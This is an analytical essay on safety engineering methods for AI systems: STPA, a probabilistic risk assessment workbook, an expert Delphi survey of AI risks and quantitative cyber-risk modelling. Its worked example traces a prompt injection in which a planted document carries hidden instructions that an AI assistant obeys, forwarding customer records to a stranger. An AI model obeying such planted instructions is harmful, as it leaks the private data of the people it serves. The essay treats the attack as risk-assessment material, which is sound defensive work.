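NASA's margin allows for hazards that engineers have missed or underestimated. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to help them miss fewer. Analysts draw a diagram of what controls what, such as a thermostat controlling a boiler, and ask how each command could lead to harm. They don't start from a checklist or a list of parts that could fail, and they don't rate how likely the harm is.

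The method is based on a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed in the early 2000s. She treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein gives the example of a butter knife and an electrical socket. Both are very reliable, but anyone who pushes the knife into the socket may be electrocuted.

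### Google's pilot

Google tried using STPA to analyze the reliability of its own services and published the results in 2021. Two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) quotes Google's conclusion that finding the defects in advance "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

That would be a very good result for a few months of work. But the figure is a judgement about what might have happened, and it's easier to see how a defect leads to an incident once the incident has occurred. The figure also doesn't show whether the same engineers could have found the defects another way. John Thomas, one of the two people who wrote Google's account, also helped develop the method and co-wrote its manual, Leveson and Thomas (2018), *STPA Handbook*.

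Google engineers describe one outage in more detail in a later article for the computing association USENIX. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program called the rightsizer cuts the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the rightsizer received incorrect data about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The cut was due to take effect only after several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the cut eventually caused a significant outage.

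The rightsizer had responded to the data exactly as its designers intended. They had focused heavily on how it calculated quotas and less on where its data came from. Google's engineers have since found the same pattern in many other systems.

### Four steps with a triage assistant

Suppose patients describe their symptoms to a clinic through an online form. An AI assistant reads each message and either passes it to a nurse as urgent or books a routine appointment.

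The analysts begin with the losses, the outcomes that the people involved consider unacceptable. Here the loss is harm to a patient from late treatment. They then look for hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard is "an urgent message is waiting and no nurse knows about it". This state could last for an hour before the patient came to harm, so staff would have some time to notice it and act. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that a nurse must know about every urgent message.

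The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. The clinic's manager sets how cautious the assistant should be, and the assistant adds messages to the nurse's queue. For feedback, the nurse marks each message as urgent or not, and the manager gets a weekly summary of the marks. Controllers choose their commands using a model of what they control, such as the manager's idea of how well the assistant is working. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, notes that accidents often occur when this model is wrong.

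The analysts then take each command and use four prompts to look for unsafe control actions, the circumstances in which the command, or its absence, would lead to a hazard. For the command "pass this message to the nurse", they might write:

| Prompt | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The assistant books a routine appointment for a patient with chest pain |
| Provided wrongly | The assistant passes on so many routine messages that the nurse can't reach the urgent ones |
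| Wrong time or order | The assistant passes on an urgent message after the nurse has gone home |
| Wrong duration | The assistant stops alerting the nurse before she has opened the message |

Finally, they build loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. Google's teams look for problems in the controller, its feedback, the path the command takes and the process under control. In the chest pain case, the assistant might misread a slang term, or the form might cut off the end of a long message. The assistant might also flag the message correctly, but the network could lose the alert or the nurse's screen could hide it below 20 others.

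A less obvious scenario starts with the manager's weekly summary, which includes false alarms but no missed emergencies because the nurse marks only the messages that the assistant has flagged. A manager who sees many false alarms might make the assistant less cautious. The summary would then show fewer false alarms while more emergencies went unnoticed, even though the assistant, the nurse and the summary were all working as designed. The clinic could fix this by having the nurse also check a random sample of the messages booked as routine.

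### A flaw in a design document

Google has also used STPA on software before building it. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a planned system for copying road closures from an outside supplier to Google Maps. After reviewers had approved the design, five engineers did an STPA and found seven flaws in it. Together they spent about 27 hours on the analysis and fixes.

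One flaw was that the system looked for new closures by comparing the supplier's latest file with the previous one, and sent only the differences to the map. Suppose the closure of 25th Street first appears in the second file, but the update fails to reach the map. The third file also contains the closure, so the system finds no difference and never resends it. Google Maps would keep sending drivers to a closed street.

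Klein and colleagues present this as a case in which no component failed. That is a slight overstatement, because an update had to fail first, and a team using FMEA might have listed that failure. The design flaw was assuming that the previous file always matched the map, so one lost update could become a permanent error.

Getting results like these takes some skill. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most people who attended the company's three-day workshop didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which proposes using language models to help with the analysis, describes the method as labour-intensive and dependent on experts.

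### The case against likelihood ratings

Reliability engineers often estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards. This is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) questions whether the assumptions of independence and randomness behind such figures hold for software and people.

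Suppose the triage assistant misses 1 in 100 urgent messages, and the nurse who skims the routine bookings would overlook 1 in 100 urgent messages if shown all of them. If these errors are independent, both will miss 1 urgent message in 10,000. But a patient who describes a heart attack as indigestion could mislead both of them. If the nurse overlooks every message that the assistant misses, both will miss 1 in 100.

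The *STPA Primer* adds that treating accidents as random leads to a reactive approach to safety. Klein has a more practical reason for avoiding probabilities: they are very hard to estimate accurately without many samples.

Leaving out likelihood also keeps scenarios that sound far-fetched in the analysis. Before Google's quota outage, an engineer might well have rated it a remote possibility that the data would be badly wrong and nobody would notice for weeks. In many screening schemes, that rating alone could have ruled out the hazard. An analyst using STPA would write the scenario down and ask what prevents it.

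### Hundreds of scenarios and a limited budget

Somebody still has to decide which scenarios to fix first. Google's engineers have found hundreds this way, and each analysis takes some weeks of engineers' time. Ranking the scenarios by severity doesn't help much, because every one ends in a loss that the team has already called unacceptable. NASA had the same difficulty with its thousands of top-category items.

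Snover, another Google engineer, says on Google's podcast that the MIT approach requires designers to deal with every scenario, as they would for a nuclear plant, and that this doesn't work for commercial software. The Google Maps team instead considers how many ways a scenario could occur and, more importantly, how much it would cost to prevent. Klein and colleagues plot possible fixes by effort and impact to find "quick wins", which have a large impact for little effort.

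Counting the ways a scenario could occur is a poor substitute for estimating its likelihood. A scenario with ten possible causes, each requiring a rare coincidence, may be much less likely than one with a single cause that arises every week. The grid has a similar problem, because a team can't judge the impact of a fix without some idea of how often the problem would occur. Likelihood therefore still affects the decision, without anyone having to write down an estimate that a reviewer could challenge.

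This matters less when fixes are easy to make. The road closure team only had to rewrite a design document, so it had little reason to argue about how often updates would fail. The clinic could also start checking a sample of routine bookings without estimating likelihood. But to choose between hiring a night nurse and buying a more reliable network, it would need at least a rough estimate of how many urgent messages arrive at night and how often the network loses an alert. Leaving out likelihood is a good rule for finding hazards, but a team with a limited budget will need to consider it when choosing between fixes.

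### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

Leveson says in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* that controlled studies have shown that her approach finds more causal scenarios than older methods. She has a stake in that result, and a longer list of scenarios doesn't necessarily contain more hazards.

Radiotherapy departments have used both FMEA and STPA. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found 62 studies, of which 75% used FMEA and 10% used STPA. A 2016 study applied both to radiosurgery, which aims precise beams of radiation at a small target. The FMEA produced 132 failure modes, eight of which had a risk priority number above 300. The STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios.

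The two methods count differently, so the totals don't show that STPA found more than three times as much. An FMEA of the triage assistant could list "urgent message not passed on" as a single failure mode, but the STPA gave at least four scenarios for it. If unsafe control actions are the fairer comparison, the STPA list was shorter. The totals also don't show how many hazards appeared on both lists or on only one, which a hospital would most want to know before choosing a method.

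Other studies in the review suggest that totals depend heavily on who does the analysis and the scope they choose. Several teams analysed two radiotherapy systems, Halcyon and Ethos.

| System | Method | Year | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halcyon | STPA | 2019 | 144 unsafe control actions, 385 scenarios |
| Halcyon | STPA | 2022 | 110 unsafe control actions, 254 scenarios |
| Ethos | STPA | 2022 | 119 unsafe control actions, 267 scenarios |
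| Ethos | STPA | 2024 | 18 unsafe control actions, 97 scenarios |
| Ethos | FMEA | 2022 | 122 failure modes |
| Ethos | FMEA | 2024 | 111 failure modes |

The two Halcyon analyses used the same method but differ by 131 scenarios. FMEAs of radiosurgery vary even more, from 99 failure modes to 409. Unlike Shebl's two antibiotic teams, these groups didn't work to a common scope, so we can't judge from these figures how consistent either method is. But the variation makes it hard to attribute a longer list to the method alone.

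### Machine-learning systems

Researchers have applied STPA to machine learning fairly often. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys 31 papers on the subject. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed three systems: a tool that warns clinicians of possible sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

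The researchers found that the main steps carried over but needed adapting, partly because AI models are opaque and their outputs can be complex. Choosing the losses can also be harder, because people disagree about which AI outputs are harmful, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss. The three cases are good evidence that analysts can use STPA on such systems, but weaker evidence that it works better than the alternatives, since the researchers were mostly reflecting on their own analyses.

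Koessler and Schuett "encourage" AI companies to use STPA and "strongly recommend" risk matrices. "Encourage" is the mildest of their three levels of endorsement. They left out techniques that engineers originally developed to assess hardware reliability.

### What stays off the list

Klein and colleagues call STPA's output a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". At best, the list is comprehensive only for the losses, system boundary and control diagram that the analysts chose.

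If the only loss the clinic lists is harm from late treatment, the later steps won't lead the analysts to a leak of medical records. The system boundary can exclude hazards too. Analysts usually draw it around what they can control. In an example from Rismani and colleagues, a roofing company can put up fences on its customer's roof but not on the neighbour's. The clinic might therefore leave out the local ambulance service, even if the assistant's advice doubles the number of emergency calls.

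The diagram may also omit something inside the boundary. If it shows the assistant only as installed, nobody has a reason to ask what happens when the supplier retrains the model and it starts to read messages differently. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* proposes adding the development process to the diagram for this reason. Too little detail can also cause omissions. A single box for "nurse", for example, would hide the handover between the day and night shifts. Google's diagrams typically have 10 to 15 boxes, and Holthaus found it hard to teach the right level of abstraction in a two-day workshop.

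A team can miss even a hazard within the diagram if they stop early or nobody knows the answer to a prompt. Google's engineers rarely complete an STPA, usually because they find so much in the first 20%. The seven road closure flaws came from about a fifth of the control structure, so the lack of listed hazards in the rest was very little evidence that it had none.

A reviewer can at least trace many of these omissions, which is difficult after an unstructured brainstorm. If the clinic's analysis omits leaked records, she can look at the list of losses and see that privacy isn't on it. To find out why it omits the night shift, she can check whether the diagram shows a handover and whether anyone applied the four prompts to it.

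## A workbook for probabilistic risk assessment of AI

Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers and NASA have used, depends on likelihood, which STPA leaves out. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to general-purpose AI. The team works at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a nonprofit project, and has built its framework, PRA for AI, into a spreadsheet workbook.

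Assessors who use the workbook describe, step by step, how a harm could come about, and judge the probability of each step. They cannot combine the failure rates of components, as a nuclear analyst can with generators, valves and breakers, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates.

### Sixty-one places to look

The workbook's taxonomy has five levels. The top level has four categories: capabilities (what the system can do), domain knowledge (what it knows that could enable harm), affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act) and impact domains (where the harm ends up). The categories divide into groups, and the groups into "aspects".

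| Category | Groups | Aspects | Examples of aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 5 | 32 | Deductive reasoning, situational awareness |
| Domain knowledge | 1 | 5 | Life and environmental sciences |
| Affordances | 1 | 6 | Tool accessibility, release process |
| Impact domains | 3 | 18 | Individual privacy and security, ecosystem processes |

The 61 aspects are divided into clusters of related hazards, which are divided into single hazards. For example, the capability group "agency" includes the aspect "autonomous data management". Under that aspect, assessors might add a cluster for tampered documents, including the hazard that an outsider plants a document containing instructions that the system obeys.

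Wisakanto and colleagues describe the individual hazards in the taxonomy as illustrative, and require assessors to add others relevant to the system. Assessors can borrow from catalogues in older fields. For example, the "Phishing" entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques, might lead them to add the hazard of an AI writing deceptive emails tailored to each victim. Assessors can also consult databases of AI incidents, ask specialists, or have a language model suggest hazards for people to review.

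The paper describes the taxonomy's two lowest levels as part of the workbook, but PRA for AI's release schedule lists them as upcoming features. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* also includes only the top three levels. In November 2025, the project's website still listed a November 2024 version as current. If the schedule is right, assessors have to supply most of the individual hazards themselves, using the taxonomy mainly as a guide to where to look.

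### Searching under each heading

Assessors find hazards under a heading by imagining that one aspect has reached the highest level plausible for the system, holding all the others fixed, and asking what harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. The travel agency in the earlier example left the payment system out of its assessment because its email agent could not access it. If its assessors had applied this method to "tool accessibility", they would have considered the widest access the agent might plausibly get, and could have listed fraudulent refunds before anyone connected the two systems.

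The assessors also separate harms of competence, such as an AI discovering a new kind of scam, from harms of incompetence, such as an AI misjudging how a nuclear plant works and giving its operators disastrous advice. An FMEA could easily miss the scam because the AI hasn't failed at anything. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harms of competence to be larger, and warn that the two can combine when a system plans well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan.

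Assessors who change one aspect at a time can miss a hazard that arises only when two are combined. Logical reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network may each be fairly harmless alone, but a system with all three could plan a sophisticated attack. Assessors therefore look at pairs of aspects in the more thorough versions of the assessment.

The number of combinations limits how thoroughly a team can examine them. The 10 groups form 45 pairs, which a team could discuss in a few days. The 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs, which would take about 300 hours to discuss at ten minutes each. They also form 35,990 sets of three. For sets of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from known threats and the assessors' own ideas instead of going through every combination. Assessors could therefore easily miss an unfamiliar hazard that arises only when three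 aspects combine.

### Severity and likelihood with numbers attached

Assessors rate each scenario's severity on six levels. These are the lower limits for deaths and damage, with some of the published examples.

| Severity | Deaths | Damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
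| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The scale starts at one death or $10 million of damage, the same threshold as the top category of MIL-STD-882E, and divides harms from there up into six levels. It has no level for smaller harms, so the theft of a single passport scan would not receive a rating.

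The limits for deaths come from multiplying consecutive Fibonacci numbers, starting at 21, and rounding the results. The first is 21, the second is 21 × 34 = 714, and the third is 714 × 55 = 39,270. The factor between steps grows from about 20 at the bottom to more than 140 at the top. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because AI harms can cascade through society, and picked the starting point to give practical levels. The formula is a convenience and isn't based on accident data.

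The workbook then converts deaths into other kinds of harm. At most levels one death corresponds to $10 million, which suggests that the published limit of $40 billion for level 4 is missing a zero and should be $400 billion. The scale for lost jobs also seems to have a misprint, because level 4 starts at 12 million people out of work for a year but level 5 starts at 15,000.

Assessors choose one of nine likelihood levels, each with a numerical band. The workbook then looks up a risk level from 0 to 9.

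| Likelihood within the assessment period | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8: 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3: 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
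| 2: 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1: 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0: under 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the likelihood levels have numerical bounds, readers can catch mistakes in the paper's examples that they couldn't have proved if the levels were only called "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The paper lists rolling a double six three times in a row at level 6, but the probability is 1 in 46,656, which belongs two levels lower. It also swaps two poker hands, putting four of a kind (about 1 in 4,000) at level 4 and a straight flush (about 1 in 70,000) at level 5. These errors matter a little because the examples are meant to help assessors calibrate their judgement.

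The workbook's capability scales have no such numbers. On the nine-level scale for how richly a system models the world, level 8 extends to "transcendent or alternate planes of existence". Two assessors would have trouble settling a disagreement about whether a model had reached that level.

Likelihood bands can also be checked against outcomes. If assessors put 200 scenarios at likelihood 7 for the coming year, between 2 and 20 of them should happen, and a count well outside that range would show that the assessors were poorly calibrated. This check is useful for fairly common events but useless for the rarest levels. Nor does putting a guessed probability in a band make it more reliable.

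The workbook loses much of this precision when it converts a scenario to a risk level. Suppose scenario A has a 20% chance of killing 1,000 people, and scenario B has a 0.05% chance of killing 100 million. The expected number of deaths is 200 for A and 50,000 for B. Yet A's risk level is 7 (severity 3, likelihood 8), while B's is 6 (severity 5, likelihood 5). Aversion to catastrophe can't justify rating A higher, because B has an expected toll 250 times higher and a far deadlier worst case.

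The likelihood scale also has a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 trillion. A globally catastrophic scenario with a probability of 1 in a billion falls in this gap. Rounding the likelihood up to level 1 gives a risk level of 6, and rounding it down to level 0 gives a risk level of 0.

### One planted document, followed to the report card

Wisakanto and colleagues trace the planted document through the six parts of what they call a risk pathway. Suppose thousands of firms use the same AI assistant, which files incoming documents and consults them when it answers questions.

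1. The source aspect is autonomous data management, because the assistant takes in outside documents.
2. The first hazard is that an outsider can send it a document with hidden instructions.
3. In the intermediate step, the assistant files the document among those it trusts.
4. A "propagation operator" describes how the danger spreads or grows. The workbook lists 26 of them, including "correlation", which fits here because one document could work against many firms.
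5. The last hazard before the harm is that the assistant finds the document during a routine query and forwards customers' records to a stranger.
6. The terminal aspect, where people suffer the harm, is individual privacy and security.

Assessors can build the chain forwards, as here, or start from leaked records and work back to what could have caused the leak. Doing both may reveal a route they would miss by doing only one.

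The paper gives no probabilities for this pathway, so the ones below are invented. Each is the chance that a step happens within one year, given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone sends a crafted document to many of the firms | 0.5 |
| The assistant files it and later obeys it | 0.3 |
| Nobody stops the transfers in time | 0.2 |
| Losses reach at least $200 million but stay below $7 billion | 0.1 |

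The second figure might come from red teaming, in which testers attack the system. Wisakanto and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which testers bypass a safety filter 30% of the time, and advise assessors to treat the result as partial evidence because real conditions may differ.

The product is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. That is likelihood 6, and with severity 2 it gives a risk level of 4. Over five years at the same yearly rate, the chance would be about 1.5%, which raises the likelihood to 7 and the risk level to 5. Two assessments are comparable only if they cover the same period, so assessors have to record the period.

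The condition "given that the earlier steps have happened" is easy to neglect. Suppose the 0.2 came from the firms' experience of accidental leaks. But an attacker who can write a document that fools the assistant can probably disguise the transfers too, so the right figure might be 0.8. The product would then be 0.012, and the risk level would rise to 5.

If the assessors had chosen only a band for each step, the answer would be much vaguer. All four probabilities fall in the top band, "1 in 10 or more", so the combined probability could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1, which corresponds to risk levels from 3 to 5. Each added step increases the uncertainty. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions a textbook that cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of estimating small pieces separately, but also raises the worry that combining the pieces loses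 whatever accuracy the smaller questions gained. Wisakanto and colleagues leave formal error bars to future research, so the report card would show a 4 with no uncertainty range.

The report card lists the highest risk level found in each of the 10 groups, with separate columns for basic scenarios, interactions and propagation. If the planted document is the worst scenario under "agency", that group scores 4. The card also gives an overall figure, the highest level anywhere in the assessment. Assessors can also map each scenario to six dimensions of systemic risk, such as governance breakdown and critical infrastructure failure. A privacy breach fits none of the six neatly, but whoever requests the assessment can define others.

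### What the overall figure leaves out

Taking the highest level prevents one alarming scenario from being averaged out, but it doesn't add up the risk across scenarios. Suppose the log contains 50 independent scenarios, each with severity 2 and a 0.3% chance of happening this year. The chance that at least one happens is about 14%, which on its own would rate a 5, but the overall figure stays at 4. A separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could notice that there are many similar ones.

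The workbook calculates risk levels only from scenarios that assessors have completed. Wisakanto and colleagues expect a team to go through every aspect in its chosen version of the assessment and to record why it searched each one enough before moving on. They describe no default rating for skipped aspects, and in the calculation as they explain it, neither skipped aspects nor unlisted hazards add anything to the overall figure.

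Adding a scenario can raise the highest risk level but never lower it, so a team that lists 5 scenarios will tend to report lower risk than a team that lists 200. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that badly chosen incentives could degrade an assessment, and a developer that wants a low score could simply list fewer scenarios. BenchRisk, by contrast, starts from the worst case until benchmark authors justify a reduction. The workbook could similarly give each skipped aspect a high provisional rating until somebody examines it.

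Even that would cover only hazards under a known heading. Wisakanto and colleagues write that unknown unknowns call for "ample buffer" in the assessed risk, but no step in their procedure adds one, whereas NASA adds a margin. The numerical bands would make it possible to add a buffer. For example, multiplying the planted document's probability of 0.003 by five gives 0.015 and a risk level of 5. But nobody knows the right factor, as with any system that has no close predecessors. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* lists unknown unknowns among the framework's weaknesses.

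### Breadth over depth

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour a wide search over a detailed one, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to "an excellent answer to the wrong question". This is sensible for screening, because a team can improve a rough estimate later, but a detailed study of one hazard does not help assess a hazard that nobody listed. Teams can choose among 11 versions of the assessment, from a quick scan of selected groups to ratings for all 61 aspects, their interactions and their propagation.

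The categories overlap on purpose, which gives the wide search some redundancy. A team could find the planted document under data management, system cybersecurity, tool accessibility or individual privacy. If each heading gave the team an independent one-in-three chance of finding it, roughly the rate in the warfarin workshops, the team would find it about 80% of the time. The true figure is probably much lower, because the same people would search under all four headings with the same gaps in their knowledge.

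A team can also consider a heading without searching it well. It might spend five minutes on "ecosystem processes", think of one hazard and move on. The prepared categories and examples may even narrow its thinking, since assessors may anchor on them, as Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge. A report card with every heading filled in could then look thorough even if half the entries were perfunctory.

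Breadth harms the list of scenarios less than it harms the decisions based on that list. A mediocre answer is enough to justify listing a scenario, but it's a weak reason for dismissing one. If the planted document's probability could easily be ten times higher or lower, a risk level of 4 should lead to more testing rather than end the assessment.

### When assessors disagree

Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend that a team do the assessment. Members first make separate estimates. If these differ a lot, they compare their assumptions and revise. This process is adapted from the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately and then reconsider after learning how others answered. The members don't have to agree, and the team records the highest estimate that remains reasonable after the discussion.

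Starting separately is a good idea, because people who hear a confident colleague first may follow that colleague. Comparing the ratings afterwards can also reveal a factual disagreement behind the numbers. One assessor may have rated the planted document "1 in 10,000" because she assumed that the firms scan incoming files, while another assumed that they don't, and someone can check which is right. But if everyone believes in a scanner that doesn't work, they will confidently agree on the wrong figure even after discussing it.

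Choosing the highest estimate guards against underestimating a severe risk, but it tends to push ratings too high. Suppose each assessor's likelihood level is equally likely to be one too low, correct or one too high. A single assessor will be right on average. In a team of five whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one person is a level too high is 1 − (2/3)^5, or 87%, so the recorded level will usually be too high. Discussion should remove some of these errors, but a system may still look more dangerous when five people assess it than when two do. This weakens the comparisons between systems that the framework is meant to support. Choosing the highest estimate also adds no caution about scenarios missing from the list.

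### A method without a track record

No one appears to have used the workbook in a published assessment of a real AI system, or to have published a test of whether separate teams get similar results with it. Wisakanto and colleagues planned to publish case studies, and the release schedule lists a detailed one as still to come. They say the workbook is undergoing initial user testing.

Wisakanto and colleagues asked experts in risk assessment and high-consequence fields to review the framework. The reviewers liked the step-by-step scenarios, the documentation of uncertainty and the practice of working in both directions, and they suggested exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. Their feedback is encouraging about the design, but it doesn't show that assessors find more hazards with the workbook than without it. Wisakanto and colleagues also compare nine approaches to assessing AI. Using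 their own judgement, they rate probabilistic risk assessment "high" on seven of nine criteria, including coverage of threats to society, though to their credit they rate it "low" on objectivity.

Shebl's experiment with the two antibiotic teams would be easy to repeat here, with two teams assessing the same model using the same version of the workbook and the same information. Because each entry belongs to an aspect, researchers could match the teams' lists more easily than they could match hospital failures described in free text. They could also use the bands to estimate how far apart the teams' likelihoods were, which they couldn't do with labels such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". If one team chose level 6 and the other level 3, their likelihoods would differ by a factor of more than 100, and possibly as much as 10,000.

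## Expert ratings of AI risks, and attempts to replace them with estimates

The probabilistic risk assessment workbook relies on the judgement of one small team. In a larger and more varied group, some individual mistakes might cancel out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 broad AI risks for a project based at MIT. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has instead tried to calculate risks by combining many small estimates.

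### Three rounds of ratings

The MIT team invited people from its database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, and let others nominate themselves. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited directly or through a colleague, 163 completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and nine members worked at frontier AI companies.

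The study used the Delphi technique. Experts answered in September 2025, then saw the group's answers and anonymous comments and could revise their own answers in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each outcome was by September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number eligible to rate a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

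These five risks had the highest average severity, assuming that nobody adds new safeguards.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
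| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. When they assumed that governments and companies would make "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts, whatever their specialism, chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Harm to AI systems themselves also received low severity ratings, though the scale's ten kinds of harm did not include it. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading those ratings as a judgement that the subject is unimportant.

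### What the averages hide

The severity levels are ordinal, and each financial threshold is about 100 times the previous one, so averaging the levels as scores from 1 to 5 can hide large differences. A risk that experts are certain will cause "substantial" harm averages 3, as does one they think is equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic. In the table, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tie at 3.49, but their probabilities of catastrophe differ by five percentage points.

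The confidence intervals are also much narrower than the range of opinion, because they measure uncertainty about the panel's average. If all 120 experts who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities answered that question, an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the 21.5% average. Probabilities can't be below zero, so many experts must have answered well below 21.5% and some far above it. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe.

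Experts could answer "don't know" when they rated who was vulnerable to a risk and who was responsible for dealing with it, though Saeri and colleagues don't explain how they treated those answers. The severity question had no such option. An expert with no idea how severe a risk might be could reasonably spread the 100 points evenly, but this would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest average in the study. It isn't clear how many experts did this, if any. A "don't know" option would have separated any who did from experts who believed the probability was 20%.

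The list of risks was fixed at 24 categories, taken from a taxonomy that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Saeri and colleagues describe no way for experts to add a category and have the panel rate it. Experts could use comments to point out gaps, but these comments didn't produce ratings. One expert wanted a separate category for people affected by a company's AI, such as rejected loan applicants.

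### Agreement without outcomes

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median, with a majority on the median. The required majority is more than 60% in their methods section but more than 50% in their supplement. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

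Arithmetic may partly explain this. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half of the ratings must be 5, so the group has nearly met the majority requirement. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this, because the ratings can lie on either side of it.

The experts' agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if they had reached the same answer independently and from different information. They read each other's reasons between rounds, and many had probably read the same reports beforehand. The exchange may have corrected misunderstandings, but it may also have spread mistakes. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with strong track records did.

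The study describes its averages as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". MIT's web summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits this caveat in a headline stating that 18 of the risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, although the text below the headline attributes the figure to the experts.

Events will provide only a weak test of the panel's averages. The probabilities add up to at least 18 × 10% + 6 × 5% = 210%, which implies that without new safeguards, about two of the 24 risks will cause a catastrophe by September 2030. But the categories overlap. For example, one AI-designed pathogen could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The averages are therefore compatible with a good chance of no catastrophe, and five years without one wouldn't refute them.

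Like the workbook's rough estimates, the ratings are a better reason to investigate a risk than to ignore one. The panel's members could all overlook the same risk, and nobody can yet check how accurate their past ratings have been.

### From a ransomware attack to a dollar figure

SaferAI's method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divides a scenario into parts that experts can estimate separately. For a cyberattack, the expected yearly loss is:

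number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of the steps, as in the planted document example. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. In one, criminals break into a small firm through software exposed to the internet, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the calculation works.

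| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance of breaking in | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then encrypting the files | 0.8 | 0.8 |
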